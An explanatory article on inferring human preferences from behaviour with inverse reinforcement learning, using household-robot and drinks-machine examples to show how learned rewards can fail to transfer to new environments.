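# Inferring human preferences from past behaviour and applying them in new situations

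## The problem of carrying preferences into new situations

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they have done. The evidence can be a sequence of actions, a record of choices, or the state in which someone left a room. The best-known version in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the person pursues that reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the person wants. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for it.

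People often cannot put their preferences into words, which is one reason to infer them and not just ask. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that we therefore have to design machines that respond to human values, whatever those values turn out to be. But behaviour only provides evidence from situations the person has already met. An AI system that acts for someone will eventually face a situation in which that person has expressed no preference, and it will then have to apply the earlier evidence there.

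### One robot, two kitchens

Suppose a household robot has spent a month watching Ana cook, unpack shopping and put dishes away in her kitchen. Ana then moves house, and the robot has to stock the new kitchen while she is at work.

Robotics researchers study tasks much like this one. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark in which a robot must place new objects in a partly filled space, using observations of one user arranging objects. The data come from real users who stocked a pantry or organised a fridge. The robot gets no detailed instructions, because repeating them for every new object or environment would burden the user.

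The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the kitchen at one moment, including where each mug and jar stands, what the robot is holding, and whether the hob is on. An *action* is something that Ana or the robot can do in a state, such as opening a cupboard. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions change the state, and they can involve chance (a plate on an overfull shelf sometimes falls). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with probabilities, so Ana's habits amount to a policy. Her *reward function* might give high numbers to states with the mugs near the kettle and very low ones to states with broken glass. These numbers are a compact way to represent what she wants, and nobody supposes that she has them in her head.

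Some evidence was available before the robot had watched anything. On its first morning, the olive oil stood next to the hob and a dusty fondue set sat on top of the fridge. The placement of these objects and the dust are *environment traces*, lasting physical or digital effects of a person's earlier actions. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching household robots about people's belongings, describes methods that infer how someone organises a home from past arrangements and the current scene.

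### The loss in the new environment

Call the old kitchen the past environment and the new one the new environment, and write $P$ and $P'$ for their dynamics, including the state in which each kitchen starts. Ana has a reward function $r$, which the robot cannot observe. What the robot has is data from $P$: states, the actions that Ana took in them, and traces of actions that it did not see. From these it computes an estimate $\hat r$. It then works out which policy would be best in $P'$ if $\hat r$ were right, and follows that policy. The error in $\hat r$ costs Ana

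$$L(\hat r, P') = V_{P'}^{\pi^*}(r) - V_{P'}^{\hat\pi}(r).$$

$V_{P'}^{\pi}(r)$ is the value of a policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward $r$ that it can expect to collect in $P'$:

$$V_{P'}^{\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value in $P'$ under Ana's reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ has the highest value in $P'$ under the estimate $\hat r$. Note that $\hat r$ determines what the robot does and then drops out, since both terms of the loss use $r$.

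In a toy case, $r$ gives one point for each morning the mugs are within reach of the kettle, over ten mornings without discounting. The robot's $\hat r$ instead rewards putting the mugs to the left of the window. In the old kitchen, the shelf to the left of the window was also the one within reach of the kettle, so the loss is zero. In the new kitchen, the kettle is to the right of the window, well away from the left-hand shelf. The robot's policy there collects ten points under $\hat r$ and none under $r$, so the loss is ten.

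Several papers build on this difference in value. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) follow an agent through a sequence of tasks and count a "surprise" to the human each time the loss reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ in every one of them. They add a term to the value that favours some randomness in the policy, to model a person who does not optimise perfectly. *Transfer* therefore means that a learner succeeds in a new environment when it chooses actions using a reward from a past one.

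The difference in value is a better measure than the difference between $\hat r$ and $r$, or between the robot's actions and Ana's. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problems with those two comparisons. Doubling every number in a reward function changes the function a great deal but leaves the best policy the same. Two policies can differ in only one state, yet the difference is serious if that is the state in which somebody has to turn off the gas. The difference in value accounts for both cases. It also allows for a learner that does well without finding the right reward, which is the kind of guarantee that Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave for their algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

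However, computing the loss requires $r$. In an experiment, the researchers write $r$ themselves and hide it from the learner, but in Ana's kitchen nobody has it. As one substitute, Arora and Doshi mention withholding some of the demonstrations and testing the learned policy on them. This is sensible, but if the withheld demonstrations also come from the old kitchen, it tests very little about the new one. Amin and colleagues have the human look at the agent's proposed policy in each new task and indicate only whether it is good enough. They say that a fault the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This seems reasonable for a misplaced mug, but less so for a jar whose contents will spoil in three weeks because the robot put it above the oven.

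### What can change between the two kitchens

In the loss formula, the same $r$ underlies Ana's past behaviour and her present wishes. Amin and colleagues relax this assumption slightly. They split the reward into a part that is intrinsic to the person and fixed across tasks, and a part that is specific to the task and known to the agent. In their example, a reward for parallel parking is easy to write down, but a self-driving car can park successfully and still box in its neighbours. Consideration for other drivers belongs to the intrinsic part. In Ana's case, "empty the boxes by six" is the task, and "no knives where a child can reach them" is a lasting preference that the robot should have learned long before.

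Even with that split, the situations the data came from can differ a good deal from those in which the robot uses the result. Such a difference is called *distribution shift*. The term covers at least four separate kinds of change, which affect different parts of the problem.

The dynamics can change. Ana's old kitchen had open shelves, and the new one has deep drawers, where the first jar put in ends up behind all the others. She still wants the same things from her jars, but it now takes different actions to get them. In the formula, $P$ becomes $P'$ and everything else stays the same. Most of the mathematical work treats this case, usually also assuming that both environments have the same states and actions.

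That assumption fails when the robot encounters an unfamiliar object. Ana's sister has sent her a pressure cooker, and the robot didn't see one during its month of observation. If $\hat r$ is a table with one number per known object, it has no entry for the cooker. If $\hat r$ depends on *features* (measured properties such as weight, size and how often Ana uses the object), the robot can compute a number, though it may be a bad one. *EgoAsk* describes methods of this sort, which infer placement rules from a few examples by the user and extend them to new objects.

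The pressures on a person's choices can also change, which is harder to notice. In the old flat, Ana had five minutes between work and the nursery run to put her shopping away, and the tins ended up on the nearest bit of counter. In the new house, she works from home and has all afternoon. Her reward is the same, and the kitchen might be too. The problem arises when $\hat r$ is inferred from the data, because tins on the counter are evidence of hurry as well as of where Ana likes them.

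And then Ana herself may have changed. Since the move she has given up coffee, and the espresso machine that used to have the best spot in the kitchen is now in her way. Here even a perfect estimate of the old reward produces a loss, because the $r$ that generated the data is no longer the $r$ by which she judges the result. (Whether the robot should always go by the newer one is a hard question in its own right.)

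In practice these changes come mixed together, and it can be difficult to tell them apart. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) reports a study of 63 people who arranged household objects. It explains their choices using four considerations: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Preferences varied between people and between the kitchen and the living room. Suppose a robot sees Ana favour convenience in the kitchen and tidiness in the living room. She may want different things in the two rooms, or she may want the same things but find that tidiness takes more effort among pans than among books. The robot can't tell which is true from the arrangements alone, but the answer affects how it should arrange a third room.

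### Reward or copied policy

Copying a person's policy is simpler than inferring their reward function. *Behavioural cloning* does this by training a model to output the action the person would take in each state, without modelling why. This would be enough if nothing ever changed. Amin and colleagues point out that when the same task recurs in the same environment, an agent can mimic the first demonstration and behave optimally from then on, without having identified the reward.

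According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to repair it. The reward still applies after such a change. If the environment has new states, the learner has to extend the reward to them, but it might have to discard a policy. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In Ana's case, a copied policy contains something like "reach up to the left of the sink and let go", which in the new kitchen drops a mug on the floor. A robot with a reward for unbroken mugs near the kettle can make a new plan that suits the new kitchen.

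A person's policy depends on both what she wants and how her kitchen works, and the reward is supposed to capture only what she wants. The data may not be enough to separate the two, because a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy, as Ng and Russell noted. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that it is impossible to guarantee that a learned reward will carry over to a new environment that leads to very different states. In that case, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, that is, on which solutions it favours before it sees any data.

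Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each learner 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, and measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments it had not seen. The reward learners computed a new policy for each test environment, while the imitators used the same policy throughout. The demonstrations came from either one environment or ten. In one version of the experiment, the ten environments differed from each other by about the same amount, and in the other, some were closely similar and some were outliers.

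| What the learner acquired | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust copied policy, varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |

*Worst loss in unseen environments, times 100; lower is better.*

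With data from a single environment, which is all our robot has, the reward transferred slightly worse than the copied policy in both versions, contrary to the classic argument. Variety in the data accounted for the large improvement in the evenly different set, where it helped the imitator nearly as much as the reward learners. The reward did clearly better only in the uneven set, with well-chosen environments. Rewards therefore seem to have a real advantage, but only when the data show the person acting under more than one set of dynamics. However, these environments are tiny, and the learners identified states and actions only by their labels, with no feature like "near the kettle" that could have carried over. A reward built on good features might transfer better from one kitchen than the rewards tested here did.

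### Revealed preference

The idea that behaviour reveals what people want is older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone. If a shopper buys bundle $a$ when she could also have afforded bundle $b$, she has revealed a preference for $a$ over $b$. As long as her preferences stay the same, she should never pick $b$ while she can afford $a$, however prices change. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no cycles of a certain kind, some utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) explains all of it. Critics replied that an observer sees what the shopper bought but not the options she turned down, and that people may reasonably change their minds between purchases. Amartya Sen and others raised the deeper objection that if "preference" just means whatever someone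 chose, the theory cannot allow for a choice that was bad for the chooser.

The difference between what people choose and what they want hardly matters to a shop forecasting sales, but it matters to the robot. Suppose Ana eats biscuits from the counter every evening and regrets it every morning. A model of her behaviour will correctly predict that she would keep eating them in the new house if they were on the counter there. But the robot decides where the biscuits go, and an accurate prediction doesn't show whether Ana would be better off with them on the top shelf. The $r$ in the loss formula has to stand for what Ana wants, and an $\hat r$ that predicts all her choices can still be a poor estimate of $r$.

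## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from actions

An IRL algorithm starts from *trajectories*, records of the states a person passed through and the action they took in each. Trajectories alone don't imply any particular reward, so the algorithm must also assume the dynamics and a model of choice, which is a rule for how a person with a given reward would act. The dynamics matter because people usually choose an action for what it leads to. With both assumptions, the algorithm can calculate each candidate reward's *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that reward would have taken the recorded actions. The estimate $\hat r$ is a reward with a high likelihood.

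Arora and Doshi describe a classical setting in which the learner sees every trajectory perfectly and knows all the transition probabilities. These are strong assumptions, and the inferred reward depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose Ana puts a mug on an overfull shelf. A robot that knows mugs fall off it will infer that she wants the mug there badly enough to risk it, while a robot that assumes the shelf is safe will infer a much weaker preference from the same action.

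### Ng and Russell's optimality condition

The strictest model of choice has the person always acting optimally, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses this one. Take a finite set of states, and relabel the actions so that $a_1$ is whatever the person does in each state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state after action $a$. Ng and Russell proved, as The Gradient recounts, that the person's policy is optimal if and only if every other action $a$ satisfies

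$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the list of state values for someone who keeps following this policy. Multiplying it by $P_{a_1}$ gives the average value of the next state after the person's own action, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the average after the alternative. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the person's action gives an average next-state value at least as high as any alternative would.

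For an example small enough to do by hand, suppose a mug is either near the kettle or far from it, with rewards $R_N$ and $R_F$. Each morning Ana can put it in either place, and she always puts it near. The values are

$$V_N = \frac{R_N}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_F = R_F + \frac{\gamma R_N}{1-\gamma},$$

and their difference is $R_N - R_F$. So the whole condition reduces to $R_N \geq R_F$. The rewards $(1, 0)$, $(5, 4.9)$ and $(100, -100)$ all satisfy it, and so does $(0, 0)$. In fact the zero reward satisfies the condition for any behaviour whatsoever, because every policy is optimal when nothing matters. More data does not help here: Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward is not *identifiable* even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would still not determine it.

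Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics for picking one reward from the set. Their algorithm maximises the margin by which the person's action beats the next best one, minus a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. It also caps the size of any single reward. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently. With a cap of 1 and a light penalty, it returns $+1$ for the near position and $-1$ for the far one. If the penalty is heavy enough to outweigh the margin, it returns zero for both. Ana's behaviour shows only which position has the higher reward, so the numbers depend on the cap and penalty the researcher chooses.

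A second version handles the more common case, where the learner has only sampled trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. It then picks weights that give the person a higher average return than the candidate policies found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the candidates, and picks new weights.

Real people do not always act optimally, though, and the condition does not allow for mistakes. Suppose Ana absent-mindedly puts the mug in the far cupboard once. If the learner assumes that she never errs, both actions must be optimal, so $R_N = R_F$ and the evidence from all the other mornings is lost.

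### Maximum causal entropy

A more tolerant approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a)$, where $f$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. The value of a policy is then the dot product of $\theta$ and the policy's expected feature totals. If a learner's policy has the same expected totals as Ana's (as many mugs near the kettle, as few breakages), it has the same value as hers, whatever $\theta$ is.

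Usually no optimal policy reproduces a real person's totals, but many random policies do, as Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey explain in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and Maas, 2008) chooses among the distributions over behaviour that match the totals by taking the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, because it assumes the least beyond the data. Ziebart and Maas developed the method on noisy records of real driving, to model which routes drivers prefer.

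The 2010 version deals with dynamics that involve chance. When Ana reaches for a plate, she doesn't know yet whether the stack will topple, so her choice can't depend on it. The method therefore maximises the *causal entropy*, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions up to that moment:

$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}).$$

The policy that maximises this while matching the feature totals satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

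$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. At the last step, $Q$ is only the immediate reward, and the algorithm works backwards from that step. These are the standard equations for optimal planning, except that $V$ is the log-sum instead of the largest of the $Q$ values. The log-sum is a softened maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0, it gives 1.31 instead of 1.

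The resulting policy is *Boltzmann-rational*. It chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. A person who follows it will sometimes put the mug in the wrong cupboard, but less often the worse the mistake is. A single slip therefore lowers the likelihood of a reward without ruling it out.

To fit $\theta$, the algorithm begins with a guess, solves the equations backwards for the policy, and then runs the policy forwards through the dynamics to see which features it would collect. Ziebart and colleagues show that the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

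$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[F] - \mathbb{E}_\theta[F],$$

where $F$ stands for the feature totals of a trajectory, $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[F]$ is their observed average and $\mathbb{E}_\theta[F]$ is what the model expects. If Ana puts more mugs near the kettle than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes up. The updates stop when the two sides agree. The problem is convex, so there is no risk of getting stuck at a poor local optimum, and standard methods converge to a maximum-likelihood estimate.

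Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter. They produced five flawed attempts at hovering by adding noise to a good controller, and trained their method and an earlier one, maximum margin planning, on them. The earlier method did badly because no cost function makes an optimal flight look like those attempts. The controller built from the maximum causal entropy estimate was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. So a learner can outperform the person it learns from, at least when the person's errors look like noise and the dynamics don't change.

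### Two buttons

Most of this machinery disappears when there is only one step. Say an office drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and Ben presses the tea button on 73 of 100 mornings. Write $r_T$ and $r_C$ for the rewards of the two drinks, and $\beta$ for how reliably he picks the better one. Physicists would call $1/\beta$ the temperature, and the term has stuck. The Boltzmann model gives

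$$p = P(\text{tea}) = \frac{e^{\beta r_T}}{e^{\beta r_T} + e^{\beta r_C}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_T - r_C)}}.$$

The log-likelihood of the record is $73 \ln p + 27 \ln(1-p)$. Set the temperature to one and call the reward difference $\Delta = r_T - r_C$. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ is $73 - 100p$, or observed tea presses minus expected ones. Starting from $\Delta = 0$, the model expects 50 presses and has seen 73, so $\Delta$ has to rise. It stops rising at $p = 0.73$, where

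$$\Delta = \ln\frac{73}{27} \approx 0.99.$$

The two rewards themselves remain unknown. Adding 100 to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $e^{100\beta}$, which cancels. Rewards of $(0.99, 0)$, $(0, -0.99)$ and $(100.99, 100)$ all predict tea on 73% of mornings. A maximum-likelihood algorithm with a separate weight for each drink could return any of these, depending on its starting point. It also can't determine whether Ben would prefer either drink to nothing, because he had no button for choosing neither.

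The size of $\Delta$ also depends on the temperature. The data determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, so the same mornings give $\Delta \approx 1.99$ at temperature 2 and about 0.50 at temperature 0.5. Ben might have a strong preference but press carelessly, or a weak one and press carefully. The difference doesn't matter to a robot that only ever picks between these two drinks. But suppose the tea has run out and a trip to the shop reduces the reward by 1.5, on a scale that someone else has set. The robot should go if the temperature is 2 and stay if it is 1, but watching Ben at the machine for more mornings can't show which temperature is correct.

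More data won't remove another ambiguity, because two readings of the formula give exactly the same likelihood. On one reading, Ben prefers tea and made 27 mistakes. Economists often derive the formula by assuming instead that he always picks the drink he wants most, but that a random amount gets added to the appeal of each drink every morning. In that case he wanted coffee on those 27 mornings, and a robot that maximises $\hat r$ by always making tea will let him down about once every four days.

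### Bayesian IRL

A maximum-likelihood estimate is one reward function, and it comes with no warning about the others that fit equally well. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps the whole range. It starts with a prior $P(r)$, which says how plausible each reward was before the data $D$ came in, and computes a posterior:

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(D \mid r')\, P(r')}.$$

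The likelihood $P(D \mid r)$ can be the same Boltzmann model as before. Suppose the prior makes every rate of tea-drinking equally likely and the temperature is still one. After Ben's 100 mornings, the posterior puts 95% of its weight on values of $\Delta$ between roughly 0.5 and 1.4. If the robot had watched only ten mornings and seen seven teas, the range would be about $-0.4$ to 2.1, with an 11% chance that Ben prefers coffee. The single estimate would then be 0.85, close enough to 0.99 that it would give little sign of the added uncertainty.

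The posterior also preserves uncertainty about the part of the reward that the robot can't learn from choices. If the prior treats the difference between the drinks' rewards and their overall level as independent, the robot's belief about the level never changes, however long it watches. Computing the posterior requires a sum over every possible reward function in the denominator. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, say that this is often intractable, so researchers either approximate the posterior or go back to a single maximum-likelihood estimate. The posterior also depends on the likelihood, so a Bayesian robot with the wrong model of how people choose will become confident in the wrong reward.

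### Demonstrations, corrections and room states as choices

Ben's two buttons are an obvious choice between options. Jeon and colleagues argue that much other behaviour has the same structure, even when nobody presents it as a choice, and they call it *reward-rational choice*. The learner has to specify a set $\mathcal{C}$ of options that the person had, and a *grounding* $\psi$, which translates each option into one or more trajectories that a reward function can score. The probability of the person's choice $c^*$ is then

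$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)},$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory and $r(\xi)$ its total reward. Only $\mathcal{C}$ and $\psi$ change from one kind of evidence to another.

| Evidence | Options the person had | Trajectories each option stands for |
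|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Initial state of a room | Every state the room could have been in | All past trajectories that end in that state, equally weighted |

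The off switch shows why the options matter. A person who presses it could have done nothing and let the robot finish what it was doing. By pressing it, they chose to have the robot stand still for the rest of the task, and that choice is information about the reward.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by considering a person who settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best option by some amount $\epsilon$. Many distributions over choices fit that description, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower $\beta$. The model specifies how much people lose on average by choosing imperfectly and assumes nothing further about how they go wrong. This is convenient, but people's errors often have a pattern.

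A learner can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, if they are independent given the reward. In a case study, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer first supplied a reward that worked in two training environments. Many other rewards produced the same movements there but different ones in two test environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison were enough to eliminate every reward that failed in any of the four environments. In a second study, which simulated queries in small grid environments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. Both studies show best cases, because the true reward was among the candidates and the feedback never contradicted it.

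### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The learner knows what the options were in a comparison because it presented them, but for a demonstration or a correction it has to guess, and the guess can greatly affect its estimate. Suppose that on 60 of Ben's 100 mornings the machine was out of coffee. He pressed the tea button on all 60, but he had no alternative, so those choices are no evidence about his taste. On the other 40 mornings he chose tea 13 times and coffee 27 times. The correct estimate is $\ln(13/27) \approx -0.73$, which means he prefers coffee. A robot that doesn't know the coffee had run out still gets 0.99 in favour of tea.

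Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye and she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If she had picked something the robot thought impossible, it could detect that its model was wrong and fall back on a safe policy, but this choice gives it no sign of an error.

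They then simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid environments with patches of lava, and gave the robot wrong ideas about which routes the person could have shown. The robot tended to become overconfident when its set of possible routes was too small and underconfident when it was too large. The median harm to its later performance was zero for every type of error, because its belief often didn't shift enough to change the best route. They also prove that errors of being too narrow and too broad cancel out on average, provided that each error is as likely as its mirror image and that the person would have made the same choice from either set. Ben's case doesn't meet the second condition, because he would often have pressed the other button if the coffee hadn't run out.

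The damage was greatest when the robot wrongly assumed that the person had the best option and also left out options the person did have. The worst losses were then about ten times the worst from either mistake alone. A separate test shows how easily a harmful assumption can arise. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that a route has to end there, so she demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed she had also considered routes that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava, so it inferred a badly wrong reward from a route she took only because she saw no other way to do the task.

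## Why rewards that fit the past can disagree in a new environment

On Ben's drinks machine, the tea button is the left one. His 100 mornings gave an estimate of 0.99 for the difference in reward between his two choices, but they don't show whether he likes tea or likes pressing the left button, perhaps because the right one sticks. Either explanation predicts a left press on 73% of mornings, so watching him for longer can't show which is right.

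Then a technician swaps the wires, so the left button gives coffee and the right gives tea. The two rewards fitted the past behaviour equally well, but they now lead to opposite actions. A robot whose reward is "tea is good" will press right, while one whose reward is "pressing the left button is good" will press left and bring Ben a coffee.

Economists have known a version of this problem for decades. In his 1976 critique of economic models, Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to the old decisions will mispredict the new ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) connect the problem to Lucas's critique in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and say that predicting behaviour in a changed environment may require finding the specific rewards that people face, not just some pattern of rewards that fits.

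### Potential shaping

The two explanations of Ben's behaviour are closely related. Suppose the cup can be empty, full of tea or full of coffee. Pressing a button fills an empty cup, and Ben empties it at the next step by drinking. He gets a reward of 1.1 for having tea in the cup and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The tea arrives one step after the press, so pressing left is worth $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$ more than pressing right, which matches the data.

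If we subtract $c$ from the reward for tea and add $0.9c$ to the reward for pressing left, pressing left is still worth $0.9c + 0.9(1.1 - c) = 0.99$ more than pressing right. With $c = 0$ the reward is "tea is good", with $c = 1.1$ it is "pressing left is good", and every value in between fits just as well.

This is a case of *potential shaping*. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the general result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same under the change

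$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. The reason is that the extra terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the following step takes it away again, so over a whole trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and that depends on the starting state and on nothing the person does. In Ben's case, $\Phi$ is $c$ for a cup of tea and zero for the other two states.

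After the rewiring, the value of $c$ matters. Pressing left is worth $0.9c$ and pressing right is worth $0.99 - 0.9c$, so the robot chooses correctly only if $c$ is below 0.55. If Ben does like tea, a robot with a larger $c$ makes him lose $0.99/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 5.21$, the discounted value of all his future tea.

The theorem holds for any dynamics, so the bonus of $0.9c$ would do no harm if the robot applied the formula to the states that its actions really lead to. The bonus would then go to pressing the right-hand button, which now gives tea. The harm comes from storing the reward by state and action, which builds in the old next state. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, explain that such a reward preserves the optimal policy only while the stored transitions match the environment.

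Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a given policy $\pi$. They assume that the person follows the soft policy of maximum causal entropy, with temperature $\lambda$. Then for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward explains $\pi$ and has $v$ as its value function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints on them, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so $n$ numbers stay free. With 20 states and 5 actions, 20 of the reward's 100 numbers are undetermined, even if the learner knows the policy perfectly.

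Setting $v$ to zero gives $f = \lambda \log \pi$, which restates the person's policy as a reward for doing whatever they usually did. Fu and colleagues find that an unrestricted version of their own algorithm converges to essentially this reward, and that it often just encourages copying past behaviour when the environment changes. This may help explain why the single-environment reward learner of Villin and colleagues transferred no better than behavioural cloning.

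### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and his co-authors, compares sources of data by their invariances, which are the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. It compares the uses of a reward in the same way. An ambiguity in the data is harmless if the intended use has the same invariance. Choosing actions in the old environment and choosing them in a new one are different uses, so an ambiguity can be harmless for the first and serious for the second.

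| Change to the reward | Why past choices don't reveal it | Effect under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number everywhere | It adds the same total to every plan | None, if the task lasts equally long whatever the robot does |
| Potential shaping, stored by state and action | The extra terms cancel under the old dynamics | Can reverse the best action |
| Move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, keeping the average | The person chose before knowing the outcome | Matters once the odds change |
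| Change the reward of a state nobody could reach | No choice depended on it | Matters once somebody can reach it |

As an example of the third row, suppose each press of the tea button gives a full cup nine times in ten and half a cup otherwise. A reward of 1 for the full cup and 0 for the half cup averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for the full cup and 9 for the half cup. Ben's presses fit both rewards equally well, but a robot that can adjust the machine's valve would start serving half cups under the second reward.

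For the last row, imagine a cocoa button that somebody had taped over. Any reward for cocoa fits Ben's record, and if a colleague removes the tape, the robot's opinion of cocoa will come entirely from its algorithm's defaults. (A drink that the robot has no description of at all poses further problems.)

All of this assumes that the person sometimes errs. If Ben had always pressed left, the data would show only which choice he preferred, as with Ana's mug. We can put a number on the difference only because of his 27 coffees, so the estimate depends on his mistakes having exactly the pattern that the model assumes.

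### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to remove the ambiguity is to rule out some rewards, for example by requiring that rewards depend only on the state. The learner then can't use "pressing the left button is good" and has to explain Ben's behaviour by what ends up in the cup.

Fu and colleagues build this restriction into *adversarial IRL* (AIRL). The method alternates between two models. A policy generates trajectories, and a classifier called the discriminator estimates whether each step came from the policy or from the expert. The algorithm updates the discriminator to classify better, then updates the policy to be harder to tell from the expert, and repeats. The discriminator has a particular form:

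$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ is the learned reward, and $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping. After training, the researchers keep $g$ and discard $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and training reaches the optimum.

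The proof also needs a condition on the dynamics called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds when every state is linked to every other.

Ben's machine fails this condition. Tea and coffee are linked because an empty cup can become either, but nothing links the empty cup to the full ones because the cup always alternates between empty and full. A state-only reward of 0.9 for an empty cup, 0.1 for tea and $-1$ for coffee therefore explains his presses perfectly. It also gets the difference of 1.1 between tea and coffee right, so it still works after the rewiring. But if a new machine lets the robot leave the cup empty, doing nothing forever is worth 9 under this reward and making tea is worth only 5.21, so Ben gets no drink.

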